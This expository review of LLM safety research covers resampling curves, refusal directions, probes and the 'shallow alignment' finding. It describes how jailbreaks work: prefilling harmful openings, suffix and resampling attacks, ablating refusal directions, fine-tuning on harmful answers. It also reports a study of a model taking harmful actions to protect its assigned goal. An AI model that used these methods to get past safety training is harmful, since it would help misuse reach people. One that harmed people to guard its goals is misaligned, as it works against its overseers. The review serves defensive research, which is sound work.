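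*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that the curve is a martingale, meaning that the average of h_{t+1} over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly h_t. The curve can jump, but it does not rise or fall on average. This limits how often a nearly settled response becomes unsettled. Suppose h_t is 0.99, so the chance of a safe ending is 0.01. If more than 2% of continuations later reached a point where that chance was 0.5, they alone would bring the average above 0.01, which is impossible. So without intervention, at most 2% of such responses ever return to even odds.

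Young also defines a harm horizon, the smallest number of opening tokens that determines whether a response is harmful. It must hold for all of a model's responses, so one rare response that turns harmful in its last sentence moves the horizon to the end. A commitment point is defined for a single response and allows for small probabilities, so it can be estimated.

The estimate requires many continuations. If 24 out of 24 are harmful, a standard one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows a 10% chance of a safe ending. Lowering the bound to 1% for a single position in one response takes about 268 continuations, all harmful.

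Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used this kind of heavy sampling on coding agents, which are models that work on software problems over many steps. They took 47 failed runs, restarted the agent from many points in each, and measured its chance of success, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They certified a run as lost once they had 95% confidence that its chance of success was below 15%.

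Four language models were also asked to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. Of 162 marks, only 7 fell where the chance of success dropped most, and 43 came after the run was already lost. About two-thirds were at steps where the measured chance did not drop at all. The location of the largest drop was uncertain in many runs, but that can't explain why so many marks were at steps with no measured drop. Reading a finished response to find where it went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for resampling, at least for this sort of failure.

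The curve also depends on what counts as harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a response as permanently harmful once it contains harmful text, so h_t goes to 1 at the first harmful passage and stays there, even if the model then apologises and stops. If the judge scores only the ending, the curve can come back down.

A value near 0 need not mean refusal, either. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in situations where it could protect a goal only by doing harm. They sorted the results into harmful actions, refusals, and responses that were neither, which gives

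P(harmful) = P(harmful or refusal) × P(harmful | harmful or refusal)

In the simulated office tasks, the rate of harmful actions was low mostly because in many runs the model never settled on either a harmful or a harmless response. A researcher who recorded only "harmful" and "not harmful" would have wrongly counted these runs as cases where the model had decided against harm.

### Critical windows

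Many resampling curves have steep stretches. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, offer a theory of why. They treat a model's responses as a mixture of kinds, here safe and harmful:

p = w_safe · p_safe + w_harm · p_harm

The weights w are the shares of safe and harmful responses, and p_safe and p_harm are the distributions of responses within each kind. We can define these by sorting finished responses, so the model doesn't have to pick a kind before it starts writing.

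With the responses sorted this way, the resampling curve follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of harm after a prefix are the original odds multiplied by how much more common the prefix is among harmful responses:

h_t / (1 − h_t) = (w_harm / w_safe) × P(y₁…y_t | harmful) / P(y₁…y_t | safe)

Suppose that a model refuses a request in 90% of its responses and complies in 10%, and that a particular token opens 0.1% of the refusals and 26% of the compliant responses. Seeing that token multiplies the odds of compliance by 260, from 1 to 9 to about 29 to 1, so the chance of compliance rises from 10% to about 97%. If only one response in a thousand complied to begin with, the same token would raise the chance to about 21%.

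A token can nearly determine the outcome of the responses that contain it and still reveal little about the outcome of the rest. In the example with 10% compliance, only 2.7% of responses begin with this token, and most compliant answers begin some other way. Young measures a position's influence by the share of variance in the outcome it accounts for. That variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and whether the response begins with this token accounts for about 23% of it. Commitment points can therefore fall at quite different depths in different responses to the same request.

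To study the transition, Li and colleagues delete the end of a harmful response and let the model finish it again. If they delete only a few tokens, the new ending will probably be harmful too. If they delete nearly everything, the new response will be harmful only as often as responses to that request usually are. The theorem gives the conditions for each outcome.

It uses total variation distance, written TV, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text. Let A be the kind of response the experiment starts with, and let B be a group of kinds that includes A. Suppose that after the deletion two things hold:

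- Prefixes from A look almost like prefixes from B, with a TV of at most ε.
- Prefixes from B hardly overlap with prefixes from outside B, with a TV of at least 1 − ε².

Then the regenerated responses are distributed almost like B:

TV(regenerated, B) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

W is the total weight of the kinds outside B divided by the weight of those inside. In words, regeneration preserves the distinctions still visible in the remaining prefix and erases the rest.

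If A and B are both the set of harmful responses, the first condition holds automatically, and the second requires harmful and safe prefixes to be nearly disjoint. When 10% of responses are harmful, W is 9, and for ε = 0.01 the regenerated text differs from ordinary harmful responses by at most 7.4%. When one response in a thousand is harmful, W is 999 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A rare kind of response needs much stronger evidence, as with the opening token.

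Now let B include all responses. If harmful prefixes still look like any others, regenerating from them produces the usual mixture of safe and harmful answers. The critical window runs from the last position where this happens to the first where regeneration stays harmful.

The paper's jailbreak example assumes that safe and harmful responses have the same distribution up to some position and become nearly disjoint within the next k tokens. Those k tokens are the critical window. For jailbreaks, the window starts at the first token because safe responses open with a refusal. The same assumption covers a case in which Anthropic's Claude, while using a computer, stopped coding to look at pictures of Yellowstone, but the two kinds of response separate much later in that case. Li and colleagues add that training on corrections would make the prefixes of safe and harmful responses overlap again,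 because a safe response could then have a harmful opening.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that windows are short or that its conditions ever hold; both depend on how the model's responses actually diverge. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B filled in five blanks in a fixed format, the chance of regenerating the same answers jumped exactly where each answer first became identifiable. The researchers then cut off ordinary reasoning by three models on seven benchmarks at successive points and generated 100 new endings from each. They looked for jumps of more than 0.5 in the chance of reaching the same answer between one cut and the next. On a set of mathematics problems, such jumps appeared in 42% of responses from Llama, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5. Responses with a jump were less often correct. These tests measured windows for answers to questions, and harmful responses may behave differently.

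### Single tokens that split the outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already looked for such jumps token by token in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They generated one response to each question. At every position in the response, they took each token with a probability of at least 5%, including those the model had not chosen, and generated 30 continuations from it. They used another language model to extract the final answer from each continuation. They then weighted the answers by the token probabilities to estimate the chance of each final answer at every position, and used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in those chances over the response.

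One question required identifying an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara instead. Nearly all the probability then shifted to the wrong answer. Other shifts came at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer, such as an opening parenthesis in an arithmetic problem.

The abrupt changes appeared in none of the questions about coin flips but in 63% of those that asked for the last letters of several names. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a response would finish without sampling an alternative token that substantially changed the likely answers. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. The method used about a million tokens per response, so they could analyse only 30 questions for each task. None of the tasks measured harm.

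Jaipersaud and Creager study a case closer to harmful behavior. In one of their set-ups, the model first chooses between the harmful option and refusal with a single answer token, then acts by calling a software tool. The token predicted the action almost perfectly. However, the prompt had spelled out what the token meant, and ordinary responses seldom contain one so explicit.

Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with human speech. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story probably won't go on to set the story in a hole, but a language model might.

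### What can be settled before sampling

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that if 10% of the responses to a request are harmful, those responses were not already bound to be harmful before the model began. A standard model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so runs with the same prompt have the same states at the assistant header, and those states cannot distinguish the runs that will end in harm from the rest. The runs' states differ only once sampling has drawn different tokens.

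Shkolnikov illustrates the argument with a guessing game. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at that point, so no run could contain its own choice. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt named the secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% probability. When an option was sampled and written into the text, their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

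So before the first token, only the distribution over outcomes can be settled. If h₀ is 0.999, the request has almost settled the outcome, and a probe at the header may well detect this. The argument is also consistent with planning, since the shared state could represent several possible answers and their likelihoods. It rules out only a difference in state between runs that have the same text so far, and it applies equally to two responses that share their first fifty tokens.

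The commitment point can also depend on how the system picks tokens. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the models answered questions about a record they had just read. The sampling procedure discarded improbable tokens, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the other cases, the models gave the false answer some probability, but sampling could never pick it. A resampling curve therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings.

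### Where training changed the model

Another measurement often appears in discussions of when a response becomes harmful. The per-token KL divergence compares a safety-trained model with the base model it came from. At each position, both models predict the next token from the same prompt and prefix:

D_t = Σ_w P_trained(w | prompt, y₁…y_{t−1}) · log₂ [P_trained(w | prompt, y₁…y_{t−1}) / P_base(w | prompt, y₁…y_{t−1})]

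The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. D_t is 0 if the two models make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Qi and colleagues computed D_t along fixed harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 had written to 330 requests. They found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

This locates the positions where training changed the model's predictions, which may not be where the outcome is settled. Suppose both models give probability 0.5 to a token that leads to harm and 0.5 to one that leads to refusal. Then D_t is 0, although the next draw determines whether the response is harmful. Now suppose the trained model begins a refusal with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, while the base model has these percentages reversed. If both openings always lead to a refusal, D_t is about 2.5 bits, although the choice of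 opening doesn't affect whether the response is harmful.

Young argues that the two quantities are nevertheless related. If training minimises expected harm plus a penalty for departing from the base model, the pressure on a position depends on how far its token can change h_t. That pressure is zero beyond the harm horizon. For weak training, and under some simplifying assumptions, Young shows that D_t at a position is at most roughly a constant times the variance in harm that the position accounts for. Because this is only an upper limit, a small D_t doesn't imply that the position has little influence. The limit is also an average over responses the model itself would write, and a safety-trained model seldom writes the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used.

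Per-token KL differs from the belief update behind surprisal, though both are KL divergences. The belief update compares one reader's expectations before and after a word arrives, whereas D_t compares two models' expectations before the next token arrives. The opening token in the example has a surprisal of 5.2 bits. About 3.0 bits come from the chance of compliance rising from 10% to 97%, and the other 2.2 come from learning which wording the response uses. D_t at that position doesn't depend on which token comes next.

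## What is settled before the first word

By the time a chat model has processed the assistant header, it has read the whole request but written none of its response. At that point, only the probability of each outcome can be settled, and for many harmful requests the probability of refusal is already close to 1. Researchers have found signals in the model's hidden states that help make refusal this likely.

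### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for such a signal by comparing averages. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the hidden states for each group at one layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

This vector, r, is the refusal direction. A request's projection measures how far its hidden state lies along r.

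Arditi and colleagues took the hidden states from the tokens that follow the user's text, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every request, so differences in their hidden states across requests must come from the requests. Researchers still use these positions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) considers seven of them at each of 16 layers, giving 112 candidate directions.

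The 2024 study covered 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction from the models' hidden states mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This shows that the direction helps produce refusals.

However, the interventions continued while the models wrote their responses, so they don't show that a refusal is settled beforehand. The direction is also only part of the mechanism. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a second direction, for a compliant persona, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that this persona gates refusal, so whether the model refuses also depends on the persona it has adopted.

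### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request could therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

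Researchers compared models' hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has read the entire request at both positions. Yet models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers deleted the template tokens that follow the request, which suggests that those tokens help produce the refusal.

Zhao and colleagues examined hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the request, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the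 reverse pattern. The hidden states were thus grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt.

The researchers also computed a harmfulness direction from the hidden states at the end of the request. In Llama-2, it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not show from refusals alone that the directions do different things.

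Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", a word that usually opens a compliant response, so this direction doesn't simply make the model refuse. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

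The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. For a request about making a bomb, it changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which, read literally, would mean it had made a bomb seem harmless. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" here answers the question and isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words that can express refusal. If so, it would favour "No" whether or not it also changed how the model represents harm.

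Other evidence for the separation doesn't depend on this test. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) reduced the refusal signal but left harmfulness easy to detect. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. In those cases, the model complied even though it contained the information needed to identify the request as harmful.

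### Refusal features on the closing chat tokens

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view than a single direction. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method to find features that affect refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

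Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama turned up in every category, and suppressing these was the most reliable way to stop the models from refusing. The researchers call these shared features refusal features and treat the category-specific ones as harm features. Zhao and colleagues had similarly found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did.

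The refusal features were most active on the special tokens at the end of the prompt. To test whether the harm features help activate them, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, and refusal feature activity on those tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also sharply reduced the probability that the response would open with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. So in these models, features that represent harm in the request help activate refusal features before the response begins.

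Successful jailbreaks interfere with this process. Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, reworded them to be explicit, and kept the cases where the model then refused. The refusal features were 73% less active on the disguised version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. For disguised requests that had failed to get a harmful answer, the differences were only 18% and 10%.

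Even so, an active refusal signal at the end of the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal. *HARC* (2026) compares three kinds of attack. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, and an attack that presents the request as code suppressed both. A third, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded even though it suppressed only the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal stayed active. Yeo and colleagues note that changing features only on the prompt is less effective than also changing them during the response. Some of what determines a refusal must therefore happen after the model starts writing.

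### Whether a probe reads the request or the response

The results so far come from interventions and carefully chosen exceptions. An ordinary probe trained on harmful and harmless requests may detect only the subject of the request. Yeo and colleagues trained one on plainly worded requests, then tested it on plain harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. A probe that detected whether the model would refuse would have grouped the disguised requests with the harmless ones, since the model complied with both.

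For Llama, the probe classified 97% of the plain harmful requests correctly but only 3% of the disguised ones, because it had learned to detect harmful requests and still did so when the model was about to comply. For Gemma, the figures were 85% and 52%. A probe restricted to the refusal features classified 66% of the disguised requests correctly for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

The direction may not track harm closely. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a forum analysis of nine models, finds that a direction computed in a similar way follows a request's style and tone more than its content. Base models, which rarely refuse anything, gave nearly the same result. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on a model with public training checkpoints, finds that directions from late in pretraining already have modest effects on the finished chat model, and that directions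 from after pretraining have much stronger effects. Both suggest that part of what these methods detect is present before safety training, and that safety training then gives it more influence over the response.

A probe on the prompt can still do more than recognise harmful requests. Howard and colleagues trained one on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one.

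In the largest test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of the harmful requests and 5.8% of the harmless ones, so predicting refusal only from whether a request was labeled harmful or harmless would give an AUROC of about 0.85. A finer measure of harmfulness might do better, but the gap between 0.85 and the probe's actual AUROC suggests that the last prompt token carries information about the refusal itself, as Zhao and colleagues found by other means.

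### Predicting the finished response

Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the response, and most refusals are obvious from the opening. *ForeSight* attempts the harder task of predicting the harmfulness of the whole response from the model's states just after the first token, one step later than the probes on the prompt.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B respond to requests from five safety datasets. Three language models judged each response, and the main experiments used only the responses on which all three agreed. That excluded about a quarter of Llama's responses, so the reported accuracy applies to fairly clear cases.

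ForeSight had the best or joint-best accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, and its average accuracy for Llama was 77%. The alternatives were general-purpose and safety models given the request and the first ten response tokens, a RoBERTa text classifier trained on those ten tokens, and other classifiers that use a model's internal states or token scores.

How good ForeSight's accuracy is depends on how often the responses were harmful. On three of the Llama datasets, RoBERTa's scores match those of a classifier that gives every response the same label, with accuracies of 60%, 63% and 72%. ForeSight reached 79%, 77% and 76% on the same datasets. The first-token states therefore help predict whether a response will be harmful, but ForeSight still misclassified 21% to 24% of the responses.

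The results for Qwen look better, with accuracy as high as 99%, but Qwen rarely gave a harmful response. In two of the datasets, all three judges called only 9 of 550 responses harmful, so each test set can have included only one or two. On one of these, ForeSight and RoBERTa had the same accuracy, 98.94%, but ForeSight scored 83 to RoBERTa's 50 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. With so few harmful responses, catching or missing a single one can account for that difference.

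Some of ForeSight's false alarms suggest that it too relies partly on the request, because they occurred when a model gave a safe or evasive response to a request on a sensitive subject. It also missed harmful responses that came with disclaimers or followed jailbreak prompts. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, its F1 for Llama averaged between 42 and 59, depending on the training set. The lowest average is about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

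The classifier was less accurate on the state before the first token than on the state after it, which fits the idea that sampling the first token adds information. But the researchers trained the classifier only on the later state, so some of the drop may come from testing it on a position it wasn't trained for.

The researchers also tried to make responses less harmful by shifting the first token's hidden state away from the direction associated with harm, while keeping the token itself fixed. The share of harmful responses fell from 79% to 70%. A random shift lowered it to 74%, so only about 4 points of the 9-point drop were specific to that direction.

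Changing the first token had a larger effect. The researchers took 25 requests to which Llama had given harmful responses and drew new first tokens when ForeSight rated the original as risky. Seventeen of the new responses were safe. Without a comparison in which the first token was redrawn at random, it isn't clear how much ForeSight's ratings contributed. But for at least those 17 requests, the model could still give a safe response after reading the prompt.

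### Refusals that sampling can undo

Sampling can also turn a refusal into another response. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 for each request that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, and about 5.5% of the samples were not coherent refusals. If every request had the same 5.5% chance, about 43% would have had at least one such sample in ten, but only 17% had a coherent response that wasn't a refusal. The exceptions were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, where roughly a third of the samples were not refusals. For most of the others, refusal may have been nearly settled, although ten samples are too few to rule out a few percent chance of another response.

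Some of these exceptions were harmless. The requests included harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily, and a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing it or giving harmful help.

Temperature shows most clearly why a strong prediction from the hidden state doesn't mean the outcome is settled. Temperature acts only on the token scores, so the state at the end of the prompt and a probe's prediction from it are the same at every temperature. Yet when Howard and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2 for Gemma-4-E4B, the share of refused requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples rose from 17% to 38%.

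Their method, refusal-gated decoding, prevents most of these departures. The system generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, it continues decoding greedily, and it returns the refusal if the match holds. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples a response from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. At a temperature of 2, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It doesn't help when the model would comply with a harmful request under greedy decoding.

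A short check is enough because refusals usually have similar openings. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful requests, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of the samples for refused requests differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of those did not match any known refusal opening, though some of these still refused in other words.

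Across the seven models, only 31 of 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding started with an offer to help, and in 29 of those the model declined before providing anything the user had asked for.

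## The first few tokens and the effect of forcing them

In June 2024 Qi and colleagues tested whether the stock opening of a refusal itself makes the rest of the refusal likely, or is only a by-product of whatever makes the model refuse. They wrote the opening themselves and let the model continue, using versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They named the problem shallow alignment, and their experiments provided much of the early evidence for it.

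### Supplying a refusal

The test set had 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then gave refusal openings to the base models, which had no safety training. These are the shares of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful:

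| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. An opening of about six words therefore made a model without safety training look about as safe as one with it. Base models are trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people who apologise and say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. An apology alone works less well, perhaps because people also apologise before doing what someone asked.

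A base model that apologised and then wandered off the subject would count as safe in this test, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model refused sensibly. Still, the result shows that a developer could remove most of the measured harm by making a few openings more likely, without teaching the model anything about what comes after them.

### Where the trained and base models differ

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme version of such training. Suppose it reduces the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to 0, but leaves the model certain to write the rest if that token is ever in place. Then

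P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

The model gives this answer only when someone else supplies the first token, and then it always does. Sending requests and reading the responses is therefore not enough to distinguish this model from one that would turn back at any point in the answer.

Real models lie between these extremes. For both Llama and Gemma, the per-token KL divergence between the trained and base models on GPT-3.5's harmful answers was mostly in the first few tokens. If a trained model's later predictions are close to the base model's, it should continue a harmful answer much as the base model would.

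The pattern also appears outside safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, who compared chat models with their base models on ordinary requests and found that the differences faded as the response went on. An opening determines much about the text that follows, including its topic and style, so later tokens may need less adjustment whatever the training is for.

### Supplying a harmful start

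To test the prediction, Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first k tokens of the same harmful answers and had the model write the rest. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Without a prefill, the model had given harmful responses to 0% of the requests in one test and 1.5% in another.

Most of the change came from the first five tokens. Even taking 1.5% as the starting rate, they multiplied the odds of a harmful response by about 48, while the next 35 tokens multiplied them by less than 2. This is the main behavioural evidence for shallow alignment. A resampling curve neither rises nor falls on average when the model samples the text itself, but it could rise here because the researchers chose only prefixes of harmful answers.

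The curve also levels off well below 100%. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of responses didn't get the top score for harm. Some of these may have been partly harmful, since a response that scored 4 counted as safe. Others may have drifted off the subject or turned back to a refusal.

An average of 57% could mean that every request had a 57% chance of a harmful response, or that 57% of the requests were certain to get one and the rest were certain not to. If every request had the same 57% chance, the overall rate would typically vary by about 2.7 percentage points from run to run. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points at 40 tokens and between 0.9 and 2.5 at the shorter depths. Many requests may therefore have been almost certain to get a harmful response or almost certain not to, but three runs are too few to be sure. Drawing many continuations for each request would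 provide an estimate of its individual chance.

The sampling settings could have contributed to this. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.9, but only from the most probable tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. If one token continued the harmful answer with probability 0.65 and the tokens that would begin a refusal shared the other 0.35, the model could never start a refusal at that point. Sampling from all tokens would have started one about a third of the time.

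Other attacks get the model to produce a harmful opening without writing it into the response. One kind adds text to the request to make the model more likely to begin by agreeing, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the same requests. Another samples repeatedly with different settings until one response isn't a refusal, and it succeeded on 54.9%. The second attack gets many tries per request, so its rate can't be compared directly with the prefill rates. But both attacks show that a model can reach a harmful answer from an opening it generated itself, which prefilling alone can't show.

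### Undoing refusal by fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can permanently change how its responses begin. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the model's parameters, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The speed follows partly from how fine-tuning works. At each token of an example, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log P(token). Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a typical later token a probability of 0.5. The loss is about 10 bits at the first token and 1 bit at the later one. Larger losses tend to produce larger parameter changes, so fine-tuning acts most strongly on the tokens that safety training had made improbable.

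Measurements on the model matched this account. Before fine-tuning, the loss and the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, were much larger over the first few tokens of the harmful answers than over the rest. After a few updates, the model's predictions had changed most at those same positions.

However, the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses 87.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original model with 40 harmful tokens in place and 68.6% for the base model. So fine-tuning probably did more than remove the refusal at the start. It may also have taught the model to finish harmful answers more fully, or the fine-tuned model may have continued its own openings more readily than text from GPT-3.5.

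### Protecting the first five tokens

If the early tokens matter so much, restricting how far fine-tuning can change them should preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues built a training objective that does this. At each position, it multiplies the usual gradient by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's probability under the model being fine-tuned divided by its probability under the original model. The two models are the same at the start of training, so r and the weight are both 1. As training makes a token more probable, the weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster.

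They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, the weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. Training can therefore keep changing later tokens almost freely, while the probabilities of the second to fifth tokens soon stop changing much.

The researchers tested the objective against three kinds of harmful fine-tuning, including one that makes the model comply only when a request contains a secret trigger. Attack success rates for Llama and Gemma ended between 79.5% and 90.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, and between 1.9% and 10.9% with the constraint. The constrained models were almost as free as before to learn the later parts of harmful answers, yet they seldom gave such answers. For these models, at least, the opening largely controls whether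 a harmful answer appears when nobody forces one.

The constraint also helped preserve safety when the training data were harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the constraint it rose only to 3.2%. The constraint slightly lowered the summaries' score on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, from 51.7 to 50.1. It reduced Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost little of its safety on harmless data even with ordinary fine-tuning, and the constraint barely affected its task scores.

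This protection is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because the company chooses the training objective. Someone who has downloaded the model can use the ordinary objective instead. The low rates also don't show how a protected model would continue a harmful start. A prefill longer than five tokens skips every position that the constraint protects most strongly, and fine-tuning could freely change the later positions. In the same study, Qi and colleagues also trained a model to turn back after a harmful start, which addresses that weakness more directly.

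### A single safety token

Forcing the opening can also make a response safer. The base models needed several words of refusal, but a safety-trained model may need only one token. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with the token "I", 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". When the researchers attacked the model and protected it with one of four existing defences, at least 98% of the responses still began with "I".

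The method first collects refusals from the model, using GPT-4 to verify them, and counts how often each first token occurs. It then draws the first token of every response according to those counts, whether or not the request is harmful, and the model writes the rest as usual. With Llama-2, the response almost always starts with "I". Earlier defences adjusted the model's probabilities over the first two or five tokens, which took more computation.

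Gu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Across eight kinds of attack, it made responses substantially less harmful, with little effect on ordinary use and almost no delay. It performed competitively with ten other defences.

It may seem odd that so ordinary a word can have this effect, since "I" could just as well begin an offer to help. Bayes' rule shows how it can. Suppose an attack leaves a model refusing 20% of the time. All its refusals begin with "I", but only 5% of its compliant responses do. Once "I" is in place, the chance of a refusal is

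0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

A model predicts the next token the same way whether the earlier tokens were forced or sampled. Forcing "I" therefore gives the same distribution of responses as sampling normally and keeping only the responses that begin with "I". In this example, most responses that begin with "I" are refusals.

The same calculation shows that forcing "I" should work only if refusals are still reasonably likely under the attack. If only one response in a thousand would be a refusal, forcing "I" raises the chance of refusal to just 2%. Forcing "I" would also stop helping if the attack led the model to begin its compliant responses with "I".

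A longer refusal would be more effective against such attacks, but the system would have to use it for harmless requests too. Gu and colleagues stop at one token because longer openings constrain the response too much and make ordinary answers worse. For example, the model can still answer a question about cooking after "I", but probably won't after "I cannot fulfill".

### Prefill in 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, but newer models have the same weakness. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that all 50 open-weight models they tested were vulnerable to prefill, including some that largely resist ordinary harmful requests. Success rates were nearly 100% for most of the models when the attacker could try every prefill in the study.

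Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched on 5 February 2026 according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Its earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, had called prefill a "powerful technique" and told developers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve a response. Qi and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers could exploit the feature.

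Anthropic explains in its current prompting guide that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds a safety reason, describing the prefilling of partial responses as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

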